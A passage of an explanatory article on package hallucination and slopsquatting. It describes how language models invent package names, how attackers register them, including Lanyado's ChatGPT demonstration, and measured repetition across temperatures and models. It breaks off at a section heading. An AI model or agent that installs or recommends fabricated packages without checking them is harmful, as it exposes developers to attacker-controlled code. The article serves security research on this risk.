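# Whether language models hallucinate the same things across models and sampling settings, and why it matters for security

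## What a fabricated name is and how it becomes an attack

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI coding assistants, sometimes name software packages that do not exist, an error researchers call package hallucination. They also invent names for code repositories, web addresses and the add-on "skills" that extend AI agents (models that can use tools to run commands themselves). A false package name usually does little harm, because the installation fails and the developer looks for another package. But an outsider can often register the missing name and then control what the next person who follows the model's advice installs. The danger depends largely on whether the same false names recur for other users, under other settings and from other models.

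Bar Lanyado's team at the security company Vulcan Cyber demonstrated the full attack in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (2023). Playing the attacker, they asked ChatGPT how to connect a program written for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, to a database called ArangoDB. ChatGPT's answers included a package that didn't exist on npm, the public store of JavaScript packages. The team published a harmless package under that name, with code that would contact their server when installed. Then, playing the victim, they asked ChatGPT the same question in a separate conversation, got the same name and installed the package, which contacted the server. The attack depended on ChatGPT giving the same name in both conversations.

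A fabricated name is an identifier that a model presents as real but that did not exist when the model produced it. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) compared every package that 16 models recommended with complete lists of the names on npm and PyPI, the package registries for JavaScript and Python. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 440,445 were for packages that were not on the lists. Many of these repeated the same name, so there were 205,474 distinct fabricated names. Both figures are minimums, because the lists may already have included fabricated names that somebody registered after seeing a model produce them.

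### How a model arrives at a name

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, and a package name usually takes several. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns those scores into probabilities, draws the next token at random from them, and adds it to the text before the next step. No step checks the output against a list of real packages. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (Andrew Nesbitt, 2025) attributes fabricated names to this process, since the model predicts likely tokens and only some of its predictions match packages that exist.

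Temperature, written T, is a setting that controls how random the draw is. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, so p_i is proportional to exp(z_i / T). Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 0:

| Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
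| 3 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it, but the order of the tokens never changes.

Several other settings restrict which tokens can be drawn. Greedy decoding, the limit as T approaches zero, always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. At T = 1 in the table, a k of 2, a p of 0.9 and a min-p of 0.1 would each remove the last token and keep the other two.

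All of these settings remove tokens from the bottom of the ranking, so they can prevent a false name that comes from sampling a low-ranked token, but not one whose tokens rank highest at every step. Spracklen and colleagues write that other hallucinations generally occur when sampling picks an improbable token, whereas package hallucinations recur so persistently that greedy decoding would still produce them. Lower temperatures did somewhat reduce package hallucinations in their tests.

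The length of a name also matters, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. A model generates a four-token name 66 percent of the time if each token has a 90 percent chance, but only 6 percent of the time if each has a 50 percent chance. Modest changes to the prompt or the temperature can therefore change how often a fabrication appears, from regularly to rarely or the reverse.

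### From a false name to running code

A package registry is a public store from which developers install software by name. The most popular are npm, which held about 5.1 million packages when Spracklen and colleagues ran their study, and PyPI, which held about 573,000. Almost anyone can publish a package on either one without asking permission, and a free name generally goes to whoever claims it first. This makes it easy for volunteers to share code, but it also means that a package's presence in the registry is no evidence that it is safe.

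Suppose a model invents a package name that nobody has registered. An attacker who uses the same model can see the name, confirm that it is available and publish a package under it. When the model later gives the name to someone else, that person's install command fetches the attacker's package instead of failing. Spracklen and colleagues note that installing a Python or JavaScript package can let its author run arbitrary code on the machine. The damage may therefore begin before the developer uses the package. If the developer then releases software that depends on it, everyone who installs that software also installs the attacker's package.

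A false name can get into an install command in several ways. Sometimes the model writes the command itself, as it did without being asked in 7 percent of the outputs that Spracklen and colleagues collected. A developer may also run the model's code, get an error about a missing package and ask the model what to install, or ask at the outset which packages a task needs. An agent may install the package without a developer being involved. Durnas warns in *What is Slopsquatting?* that an agent with permission to install packages without confirmation will do so.

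Spracklen and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the victim's model but not alter it, and that the victim installs what the model recommends without sufficient checking. The victim need not be especially careless, because checking becomes much harder once someone registers the fabricated name. Before that, a quick search of the registry shows that the package doesn't exist. Afterwards, the same search finds a package, and the developer has to judge whether its publisher is trustworthy.

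### Slopsquatting and typosquatting

Registering names that models fabricate is called slopsquatting, a blend of "AI slop" and "typosquatting", according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Informal discussion on 'slopsquatting' and package hallucination attacks* (2025). The word comes from an April 2025 conversation between Nesbitt, who created the open-source data service Ecosyste.ms, and Seth Larson, developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation. They were discussing the logs in which registries record requests for packages that do not exist. Anyone reading those logs could see which of these packages people were trying to install, and so which names were most worth claiming. Nesbitt said the practice needed a good name, Larson suggested "slopsquatting", and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. Gooding (2025) explained the term on the security company Socket's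 blog on 8 April, in *The Rise of Slopsquatting*.

Typosquatting is much older. The attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for someone to type it by mistake. Durnas's example is crossenv, which an attacker published on npm in 2017 to catch people who wanted cross-env. Because a typosquatted name has to resemble a popular one, a registry can roughly predict which names to check, and npm now blocks new names that are too similar to existing ones.

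Fabricated package names often aren't close misspellings of real ones. According to Gooding's summary of data from Spracklen and colleagues, only 13 percent were simple typo variants, 38 percent moderately resembled a real package name, and nearly half had very little resemblance to one. A filter for near-misspellings would therefore miss most of them. A slopsquatter can also query the model to see which names it fabricates, whereas a typosquatter has to guess which mistakes people will make.

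It can still be hard to tell from the outside which of the two has happened. Durnas describes a malicious npm package called unused-imports, which npm has since put under a security hold. The real package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports. A model could easily shorten the name this way, and so could a person working from memory. Durnas concedes that Aikido, the security company that published the article, cannot prove what the attackers intended.

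Nesbitt notes that a name that looks fabricated may belong to a private package in use inside a company. Companies give private packages names that appear in no public registry, and some of those names have leaked into the text on which models train. If a model produces one of these names, anyone who published a public package under it could reach the company's developers through dependency confusion, an older attack in which installation software fetches a public package instead of the private one with the same name. Nesbitt called this combination speculative and had seen no documented case of it.

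### Three kinds of consistency

Lanyado's demonstration required one model to give one team the same false name twice. An attack on strangers requires more, and writers on the subject often use "consistent" or "repeatable" without saying which of three things they mean.

The narrowest test is to send one model the same prompt ten or a hundred times and count how often a given name appears. This shows how much random sampling alone makes the answers vary. Requiring the name to appear every time is demanding, because a name with a 90 percent chance of appearing in any one answer will appear in all of ten independent answers only about 35 percent of the time.

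Real users, however, word their questions differently from the attacker, and their coding tool may add its own instructions or run at another temperature. A false name is worth registering only if it still appears after at least some of these changes, which repeating an identical prompt cannot show. Lanyado's 2023 demonstration is ambiguous about whether the wording changed, because he describes the victim's question as the same as the attacker's in one place and as similar in another.

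Whether different models produce the same false name is a separate matter. One model might return a name every time while no other model ever produces it, which would endanger only that model's users. Two models might also share a name that each produces once in a thousand answers, so hardly any user of either would see it. Names that are both shared and frequent are the most useful to attackers, because a single registration could reach users of competing products. They also help defenders, because a block list compiled from one model's output would also protect users of another.

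### The first counts

Spracklen and colleagues trace the earliest warnings to 2021, when researchers suggested that code-writing models might recommend malicious or typosquatted packages but judged the risk low. Those researchers did not explicitly consider packages the models made up.

In an early measurement, published in a 2023 post, Lanyado asked ChatGPT 201 questions about Node.js and 227 about Python, based on popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. (His later account gives the total as 457.) ChatGPT named at least one unpublished package in response to more than 40 of the Node.js questions and more than 80 of the Python ones, a little under 30 percent overall. But after each answer he asked for further packages, which gave the model more chances to name an unpublished one.

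Lanyado, who had by then moved to Lasso Security, reported a larger test in March 2024 in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. He put 47,803 "how to" questions covering five programming languages to four models. He kept a standard instruction telling the model to admit when it did not know an answer, which he expected to make fabrication harder. To measure repetition, he randomly picked 20 questions that had produced a fabricated package and asked each model every question 100 times.

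| Model | Answers with a fabricated package | "Repetitiveness" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 64.5% | 14% |
| Cohere Coral | 29.1% | 24.2% |

The right-hand column is hard to interpret because Lanyado does not say how many of the 100 runs had to return a name before it counted as repetitive. Twenty questions is also a small sample.

The middle column counts answers, whereas Spracklen and colleagues count individual package recommendations. They found rates of 4.05 percent for GPT-4 and 5.76 percent for GPT-3.5, and said that Lanyado's rates were several times higher. Much of that gap could come from the difference in what is counted. If an answer names five packages and each name has an independent 5 percent chance of being fabricated, the answer has a 23 percent chance of containing at least one fabricated name.

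An attacker could not use many of the fabricated names. Packages for the language Go have no central registry, and the fabricated ones often pointed to web domains or user accounts that somebody already owned. Microsoft's .NET has a registry, but it reserves certain prefixes for their owners. In the GPT-4 results that Lanyado gave to The Register, a technology news site, 1,150 of 3,713 answers about Go contained a fabricated package, but only 109 contained an exploitable one. Of 5,141 answers about .NET, 1,476 contained a fabricated package and 1,093 contained an exploitable one. Python and Node.js had no comparable barrier. To test this, Lanyado registered one recurrent Python name himself, and it was downloaded thousands of times.

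He also compared the false names across models and found 215 that all four had produced. Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 had the most in common, and Cohere's model and GPT-4 had the least. This was early evidence that models from different companies can fabricate the same names, but it doesn't give a rate of overlap. The usual measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of names two models share by the number that either produced, and Lanyado's post lacks the totals needed to calculate it. The post also doesn't break the 215 down by language, so some may have been Go or .NET names that no outsider could register. And because he pooled each model's output over tens of thousands of questions, a name could be counted after appearing only once per model, in answer to four different questions.

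## How often one model repeats itself, and what temperature changes

Lanyado's repetition figures came from only twenty questions. Spracklen and colleagues ran a larger test for a study they presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are out of date, but later papers still cite the test as evidence that a model repeats the names it fabricates.

### The study behind the figures

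The 16 models were three GPT models from OpenAI and 13 open models that anyone can download, including versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral. Half of the prompts were popular programming questions from Stack Overflow, spread over 240 topic tags. For the other half, the team used another model, Llama-2 70B, to turn each description of the most downloaded packages in each language into a one-sentence coding task. Together, the two halves gave about 19,200 prompts per language. Fourteen models answered in both Python and JavaScript, and two Python specialists answered only in Python, for a total of 30 runs and 576,000 code samples.

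Import statements don't reliably show which packages a piece of code needs, because they name modules, and a module often has a different name from the package that contains it. So besides reading the install commands, the team queried the model twice more for each sample. One query showed the model its own code and asked which packages the code needed. The other gave the model the original task and asked which packages would help.

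The GPT models fabricated 5.2 percent of the packages they named, and the open models 21.7 percent. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 percent in Python, and CodeLlama 7B the highest, at 26 percent in Python and 36 percent in JavaScript. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found rates of 3.6 to 5.0 percent. The one open model among them was no worse than the rest.

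Spracklen and colleagues limited their repetition and temperature tests to Python and four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B.

### Asking the same question ten more times

The team randomly picked 500 prompts that had produced a fabricated name, ran each one ten more times, and counted how often the original name came back. They report that 43 percent of the names came back every time, 39 percent never did, and 58 percent came back more than once. The remaining rows of this table are calculated by subtraction from those figures. The right-hand column shows the results expected if every name had the same 9 percent chance of returning.

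| Returns in ten reruns | Share of names | Expected if every name had p = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 39% |
| One | 3% | 39% |
| Two to nine | 15% | 22% |
| Ten | 43% | practically 0% |

The 9 percent comes from the first row. If a name reappears with probability p in each independent rerun, it is absent from all ten with probability (1 − p)^10, and setting this to 0.39 gives a p of about 0.09. But a name with that probability would reappear in all ten reruns only about 3 times in 100 billion. Fitting p to the last row fails just as badly, because a p of 0.92 gives the 43 percent but means that almost no name would be absent from all ten.

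No other single chance of returning fits all the names either. Averaged over all the names, the chance of returning in any one rerun is between 46 and 57 percent, depending on how the middle group is distributed. If a coin toss decided whether each name returned in each rerun, only one in a thousand would return every time and one in a thousand would never return.

There must be at least two populations. If all the names that returned more than once share one probability, that probability is about 0.97, since 43 of the 58 percentage points belong to names with a perfect score. At the other end, 13 names never returned for every one that returned exactly once, which fits a probability below 1 percent. Real names will vary more than this two-group model allows, but few of them can lie in the middle. (The exact share of single returns is less certain than the rest, because the paper elsewhere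 describes the 58 percent as names repeated "within 10 iterations", which would conflict with the 39 percent that never came back.)

An average repeat rate therefore doesn't show which group a particular name belongs to, which is what an attacker or a defender most wants to know. Seeing the name once also reveals little about this, but a few reruns usually settle it. A name with a 97 percent chance of returning will be absent from three reruns in a row about once in 37,000 tries. Ten reruns are too few to distinguish a name with a 1 percent chance of returning from one that will never return, and researchers who study fabricated repositories have since used 100.

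The 43 percent figure depends on the sampling settings, which the paper does not state for this test. In the main runs, the team used a temperature of 0.7 when the model wrote code but only 0.01 when it listed packages. At 0.01, the model almost always picks the most likely token. If one token leads another by 51 percent to 49 at a temperature of 1, it is chosen about 98 percent of the time at 0.01. If the repetition test used the same settings, the low temperature in the listing step would explain many of the names that came back every time, and much of the variation would come from the code written before that step. Someone using a chatbot at a temperature of 1 might see the same names less often.

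The choice of prompts also matters, because all 500 had already produced a fabrication. Suppose a model has 10 false names that it produces every time it gets the relevant prompt, and 1,000 others that each have a 1 percent chance of appearing when theirs comes up. One pass through the prompts would produce all 10 persistent names and about 10 of the rare ones. Rerunning the prompts that produced these names would then suggest that half of the model's false names are persistent, when only about 1 percent are. The 43 percent describes the names that show up in a single pass, which an attacker with a small budget would collect, not all the false names a model could produce. It also leaves out prompts that gave a clean answer the first time and might fail on the second.

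Some false names evidently return when the question changes, according to Churilov's partial evidence from newer models, though the prompts may have covered similar tasks. He ran each prompt only once per model, so his data don't show how often a name returns when the same prompt is repeated. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest fabrication rate in his study, produced 1,098 fabricated mentions but only 605 distinct names. About 935 of its answers contained at least one fabrication. At most 605 of those answers can have introduced a new name, so at least 330, or roughly a third, contained only names that had already appeared in answers to other prompts.

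### What a low temperature does to a false name

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more repetitive, but it makes them more accurate only if the most likely answer was already correct. This is because a token with probability p_i at T = 1 has a probability proportional to p_i^(1/T) at temperature T. Halving the temperature squares every probability, then rescales them to add up to one.

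Suppose a model is about to name a package and has three possible one-token names, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at T = 1. Setting T = 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which total 0.38, so the probability of the most likely name rises from 50 percent to 0.25 / 0.38, or about 66 percent.

| Name | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
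|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 42% | 50% | 66% | 92% |
| Second | 32% | 30% | 24% | 7% |
| Third | 26% | 20% | 11% | 1% |

If the most likely of the three package names is real and the other two are fabricated, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 cuts the chance of a fabrication from 50 percent to 8 percent, and greedy decoding reduces it to zero. If the most likely name is fabricated and the other two are real, the same temperature change raises the chance of a fabrication from 50 percent to 92 percent, and greedy decoding makes it certain.

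Temperature has an even stronger effect on repetition. The leading name appears in every answer in about 0.1 percent of sets of ten independent answers at T = 1, 1.5 percent at T = 0.5, and 43 percent at T = 0.2. A low temperature can thus make an occasional false name frequent enough that an attacker could rely on it, while it removes other false names from the output.

When a name spans several tokens, however, greedy decoding does not always produce the most probable name, because temperature acts on each token separately. Suppose a name can begin with token A (60 percent) or token B (40 percent). A has three possible endings, with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent, and B has only one. At T = 1, the B name is the most common, at 40 percent, while the best A name, which greedy decoding would produce, appears only 24 percent of the time.

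| Name | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B with its only ending | 40% | 31% | 12% | 0% |
| A with its likeliest ending | 24% | 33% | 60% | 100% |

Greedy decoding picks A because A is the most likely token at the first step, and from there it can never reach the B name. Temperature can therefore change how whole names rank, even though it never changes the ranking of tokens at any one step. A list of the false names a model produces most often at one temperature may be a poor guide to the most frequent ones at another. A different temperature may also change the text before the name, leading the model to a different solution that needs a different kind of package.

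### Fabrication rates at different temperatures

Spracklen and colleagues varied the temperature of each model from its minimum to its maximum, which was 2 for the OpenAI models and 5 for the open ones. Every model fabricated more packages as the temperature rose. The OpenAI models' fabrication rates rose slightly between 0 and 1 and steeply between 1 and 2, reaching 8.9 percent for GPT-4 and 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5. At the highest settings, the open models named more fabricated packages than real ones.

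The steep part of the curve matters less for slopsquatting than it seems to, because high temperatures spread the output over many different names. In the earlier example, a four-token name appears 66 percent of the time at T = 1. If each of its tokens has only one alternative, the name's share falls to 32 percent at T = 2 and 14 percent at T = 5. With a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, the fall would be much steeper. A model at its maximum temperature probably invents many names that will never appear again.

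The team also tried excluding improbable tokens. They set top-p to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and for the two open models they also set top-k to 5, 10 and 15 and min-p to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These filters should have removed many of the false names that came from sampling improbable tokens, but the fabrication rate rose by an average of 1.16 percent. This result is better evidence than the repetition test that many false names consist of tokens the model ranks highly, because the repetition test's settings are unstated.

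A newer comparison shows the two halves of the worked example in real models. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 4,000 tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust to eight small open models, once at a temperature of 1 and once with greedy decoding. Averaged over all models and languages, greedy decoding lowered the share of fabricated packages from 29.7 to 25.6 percent. The models differed widely around that average, as these simple averages over the four languages show:

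| Model | Temperature 1 | Greedy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.9% | 23.3% | −23.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37.9% | 23.5% | −14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 26.3% | 18.8% | −7.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.4% | 16.8% | −1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 17.6% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 38.9% | 51.7% | +12.8 |

The table omits DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose published rates are identical under both settings in all four languages. That is implausible for two different ways of choosing tokens, so the published figures may contain an error. Without those two models, the average falls from 30.7 to 25.3 percent.

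Greedy decoding halved the fabrication rate for the smaller Qwen model, so most of its fabrications at a temperature of 1 must have come from tokens that were not the most probable. For the smaller DeepSeek model, the false names were the most probable choice more often than sampling at a temperature of 1 would suggest. Advice to lower the temperature would therefore help users of the Qwen model but harm users of the DeepSeek model.

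Greedy decoding also made the models name fewer packages. In Python, they named about 80,000 at a temperature of 1 and about 48,000 with greedy decoding. As a result, the number of fabricated mentions fell by more than half, although the fabrication rate fell by only a fifth. The number matters more than the rate for a developer who installs every package a model names.

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) found that temperature had no effect on how often models fabricated crates, the packages used in the programming language Rust. The study tested four models at different temperatures on 2,794 coding tasks. The share of fabricated crates stayed between 16.2 and 26.1 percent, with no upward trend. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, it ranged only from 20.65 to 21.10 percent as the temperature went from 0 to 5.

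An analysis of variance tested this formally, using the 20 rates from the five temperatures, between 0 and 2, that all four models had in common. It compares the differences between temperatures with the variation that remains after removing the average differences between models and between temperatures. A ratio, F, close to 1 means that the temperatures differ by no more than the remaining noise would lead one to expect. Temperature had no significant effect (F(4, 12) = 0.92, p = 0.49), but the choice of model did (F(3, 12) = 5.04, p = 0.017).

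Zheng and colleagues' null result is weaker than it looks, because the analysis assumes that temperature shifts every model's hallucination rate in the same direction. If lowering the temperature raises the rate for one model and lowers it for another, the two changes partly cancel, and the analysis treats what remains as noise. Djire and colleagues found this pattern in Rust. Greedy decoding cut the smaller Qwen model's rate from 63.1 to 31.7 percent but raised the smaller DeepSeek model's from 49.1 to 70.7 percent. Those models are much smaller than most that Zheng and colleagues studied, so both results can be right, but the null result cannot rule out large effects that differ from model to model.

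The way the Rust study identifies crates may also have made the effect look smaller. Zheng and colleagues count any name in the code that refers to an unknown crate, and report that 45 percent of the supposed fabrications were real modules from Rust's own libraries that the models had referred to incorrectly. Five of the ten most frequent names look like ordinary Rust types with a stray letter in front, which suggests an error in the software that extracted the names. Such errors would occur at every temperature and flatten the curve.

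The Qwen result at a temperature of 5 is also odd because the output should be noise. Suppose the leading token scores 15 points above each of 100,000 others. Its chance of being chosen is 97 percent at T = 1 but only 0.02 percent at T = 5. The models ran with their default configurations, so a default filter may have removed nearly all the lower-ranked tokens before the temperature could take effect.

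### Whether the names stay the same

A fabrication rate does not show whether a model repeats itself. In the earlier example, three names have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the most likely name is the only false one on half of all prompts and the only real one on the other half, the overall fabrication rate is 50 percent at every temperature, because lowering the temperature adds as many fabrications on the first half as it removes on the second. But on the first half, the false name almost never appears in all ten of ten runs at T = 1, and does so 43 percent of the time at T = 0.2. The fabrication rate can therefore stay flat, as it did in the Rust study, even if the names become much more or less predictable.

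To test whether the same fabricated names recur across temperatures, researchers would need to collect the names produced at two temperatures and count how many appear in both sets. None of these package studies reports such a count. Churilov writes that Spracklen and colleagues characterised fabricated names by their "persistence across temperatures", but the Spracklen paper gives only the fabrication rate at each temperature.

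On multiple-choice tests, how often a model is wrong can differ widely from how often it repeats the same wrong answer. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each question in a general-knowledge test ten times, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. They called an answer consistent if the model gave it at least nine times out of ten. The table shows the average error rate and the share of all questions to which a model consistently gave a wrong answer.

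| Model | Errors at 0.3 | at 0.7 | at 1.0 | Consistently wrong at 0.3 | at 0.7 | at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 36% | 37% | 38% | 22% | 12% | 7% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 52% | 52% | 54% | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 17% | 18% | 18% | 15% | 12% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 18% | 17% | 16% |

Raising the temperature cut Llama 3 8B Instruct's share of consistently wrong answers by two thirds but barely changed its error rate, so the error rate alone would not reveal the effect. The two larger models changed much less. Even at a temperature of 1, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same wrong answer nearly every time on 16 percent of the questions, so a higher temperature may do little to stop the strongest models from repeating an error.

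These tests offered only four options, which makes repetition much easier than it is for package names, where the possible errors are countless. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) is a closer comparison because its answers are travel destinations, an open-ended set of names. The study varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1 for six combinations of airport and traveller profile. In all six, higher temperatures spread the answers more widely and reduced the share that went to the five most common destinations. The sets of top-five answers overlapped most at low temperatures, as measured by Jaccard similarity. Package names probably follow the same pattern, but destinations are real places that appear often in training text, and a fabricated package name may not stay among the most common answers as reliably.

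In a small experiment, Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a coding assistant that checks each package in its output and, if one looks false, tries again at a higher temperature. With Llama 3.1 8B, 114 of 300 prompts triggered a retry, and the retry fixed only 28 of them. The other 86 answers still contained a suspect name, but Raj and Sahu do not say whether it was the same one. About half of the names their system flagged were registered packages with suspicious records rather than nonexistent ones. Still, the 75 percent failure rate after a retry suggests that the model keeps naming suspect packages for some prompts, though not necessarily the same ones.

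### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding should always give the same output for the same prompt, and on one machine with fixed software it often does. When Djire and colleagues ran their greedy tests three times, the average fabrication rates in Python and Ruby did not vary. Commercial services are less predictable, mainly because of rounding.

Computers store most values with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the machine adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

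A language model performs many such additions to score each token. To save time, a service processes many users' requests together in a batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the software orders the additions according to the batch's shape. The same prompt can therefore receive slightly different scores depending on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. If the two leading tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards may change. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this dependence on the batch as a primary reason that most services give varying answers. Specially written software can remove the dependence, making outputs identical whatever the batch.

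The number format matters too. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models on identical hardware in two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Depending on the model and the test, between 49 and 100 percent of prompts gave different outputs in the two formats. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) kept the format fixed and changed the hardware configuration. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and mathematics problems, over 90 percent of the outputs diverged in BF16, but only 2.2 percent did in FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps more digits. Outputs that diverged in the more precise formats usually did so much later in the text.

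Those percentages overstate the effect on package names, because they count a difference anywhere in a long answer. Rounding can change which of two tokens ranks first only when their scores are close. At T = 1, the gap between two tokens' scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If one token has a 97 percent chance and the only alternative has 3 percent, the gap is about 3.5 points. In BF16, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are an eighth of a point apart, so a rounding error of one step would not come close to reversing the order. At 51 percent against 49, the gap is only 0.04 points and the order could easily flip. Rounding errors should therefore not change the most persistent false names at the moment the model writes them. Those names can still disappear if an earlier near-tie flips and the model writes a different solution that needs other packages.

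Models sometimes change their final answers even at temperature zero. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) sent 38 models four versions of each of 60 economics problems, five times each, at that setting. The consistency score was 1 if the final answer never changed over the five calls, and it fell by 0.2 with each change. The averages were between 0.86 and 0.88, so a model changed its final answer about twice in every three sets of five calls. Rounding may not have been the only cause, because all requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes each one to a company hosting the model, and different hosts may use different hardware and number formats.

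A provider can also replace the model behind a name, and no temperature setting prevents this. Churilov requested DeepSeek's model through the label "deepseek-chat", which nominally meant version 3.2 in April 2026, but responses from the same period carried the identifier of a version 4 model. He could not tell whether the change happened during his tests or shortly after them. A list of false names collected before such a change may no longer match the names the new model invents, and someone who saw only the outputs might mistake the replacement for randomness.

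### Models without a temperature control

Many reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, do not let users set the temperature. OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, accept only the default value. Users therefore cannot switch to greedy decoding, and the intermediate steps may differ from one run to the next. This would make false package names less repeatable only if different steps led to different names.

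Akimitsu's experiment offers a hint, though the differences are small and come from economics problems. Putting an irrelevant passage in a problem lowered the five-call consistency score by 0.015 for models that reason by default. It raised the score by about 0.017 for models with no reasoning mode, but they also got more answers wrong when the passage was added. Some of the reasoning models may not have applied the temperature-zero setting, in which case part of their variation was ordinary sampling.

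A fixed temperature also removes one obstacle for an attacker. With an adjustable model, a name found at temperature zero may be rare at the setting a victim's coding tool uses, as the two-token example showed. When everyone must use the default, the attacker's tests and the victim's queries run at the same temperature. However, neither an attacker nor a defender compiling a block list can then find the leading name with a single greedy query, so both have to repeat the prompt and count how often each name appears.

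## How far different models invent the same package names

The more models invent the same package name, the more people an attacker could reach by registering it. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that models rarely shared invented names. In 2026, Churilov found 104 invented names that five leading models all produced. These findings are consistent because most invented names come from a single model, but the few that appear most often tend to come from many.

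### The 2024 count

Spracklen and colleagues counted how many models had produced each of the 76,489 distinct false names from their 16 Python runs. About 62,000 of the names (81 percent) each came from just one model, and about 14,500 came from two or more. The number of names fell almost exponentially as the number of models producing them rose. Real packages were spread much more evenly across the models.

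The team found this surprising because many of the models were related. The 16 included three GPT models, four versions of CodeLlama and three of DeepSeek, and models from one family presumably learn from much the same data. Yet each model produced false names that no other model did. The team concluded that all models hallucinate packages, but that the names are generally specific to one model.

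The 81 percent figure partly reflects how much some models fabricated. Suppose model A produces 1,000 false names and model B produces 100, all of them also produced by A. Then 90 percent of the distinct names come from only one model, even though A repeats every one of B's. The real models' fabrication rates differed almost as widely. A few prolific open models probably supplied most of the 76,489 names, and the models that fabricated less could not have produced them all. The 81 percent figure therefore doesn't show how many of GPT-4 Turbo's false names other models also produced.

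It also doesn't show how often each name came up, so a name that one model produced once in 19,200 answers counts as much as a name that ten models produced hundreds of times. But Spracklen and colleagues note that only the most common names came from more than one model.

### Five models from 2026

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts were 20,163 questions from Stack Overflow and 19,806 written by a language model, split evenly between Python and JavaScript. Each model answered each prompt once, between 22 and 28 April 2026. The stored data contains 199,840 answers, with five of Sonnet's missing.

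His software collected package names only from the install commands and import statements in each answer. The 2024 study also asked each model to list the packages it needed, so the two studies' rates are only roughly comparable.

In November 2026 he looked up every candidate name in the live registries. He counted a name as absent only if two separate lookup services both failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the package existed, he still counted its name as fabricated when the creation date was later than the model's answer. He wrote down most of these rules before making any live check and published a log of later changes.

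| Model | Fabricated share of mentions | Answers with a fabrication | Fabricated mentions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1,098 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 1,407 | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 1,625 | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1,251 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 982 | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest hallucination rate per mention and the lowest per answer, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Churilov counts all such answers as refusals, including empty ones.

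All five models fabricated package names more often in Python (4.4 to 6.0 percent of mentions) than in JavaScript (1.7 to 2.9 percent), the reverse of the 2024 result. Across all models, the fabrication rate was also higher on the model-written prompts (4.8 to 5.4 percent) than on the Stack Overflow questions (2.3 to 3.1 percent).

### How much the lists overlap

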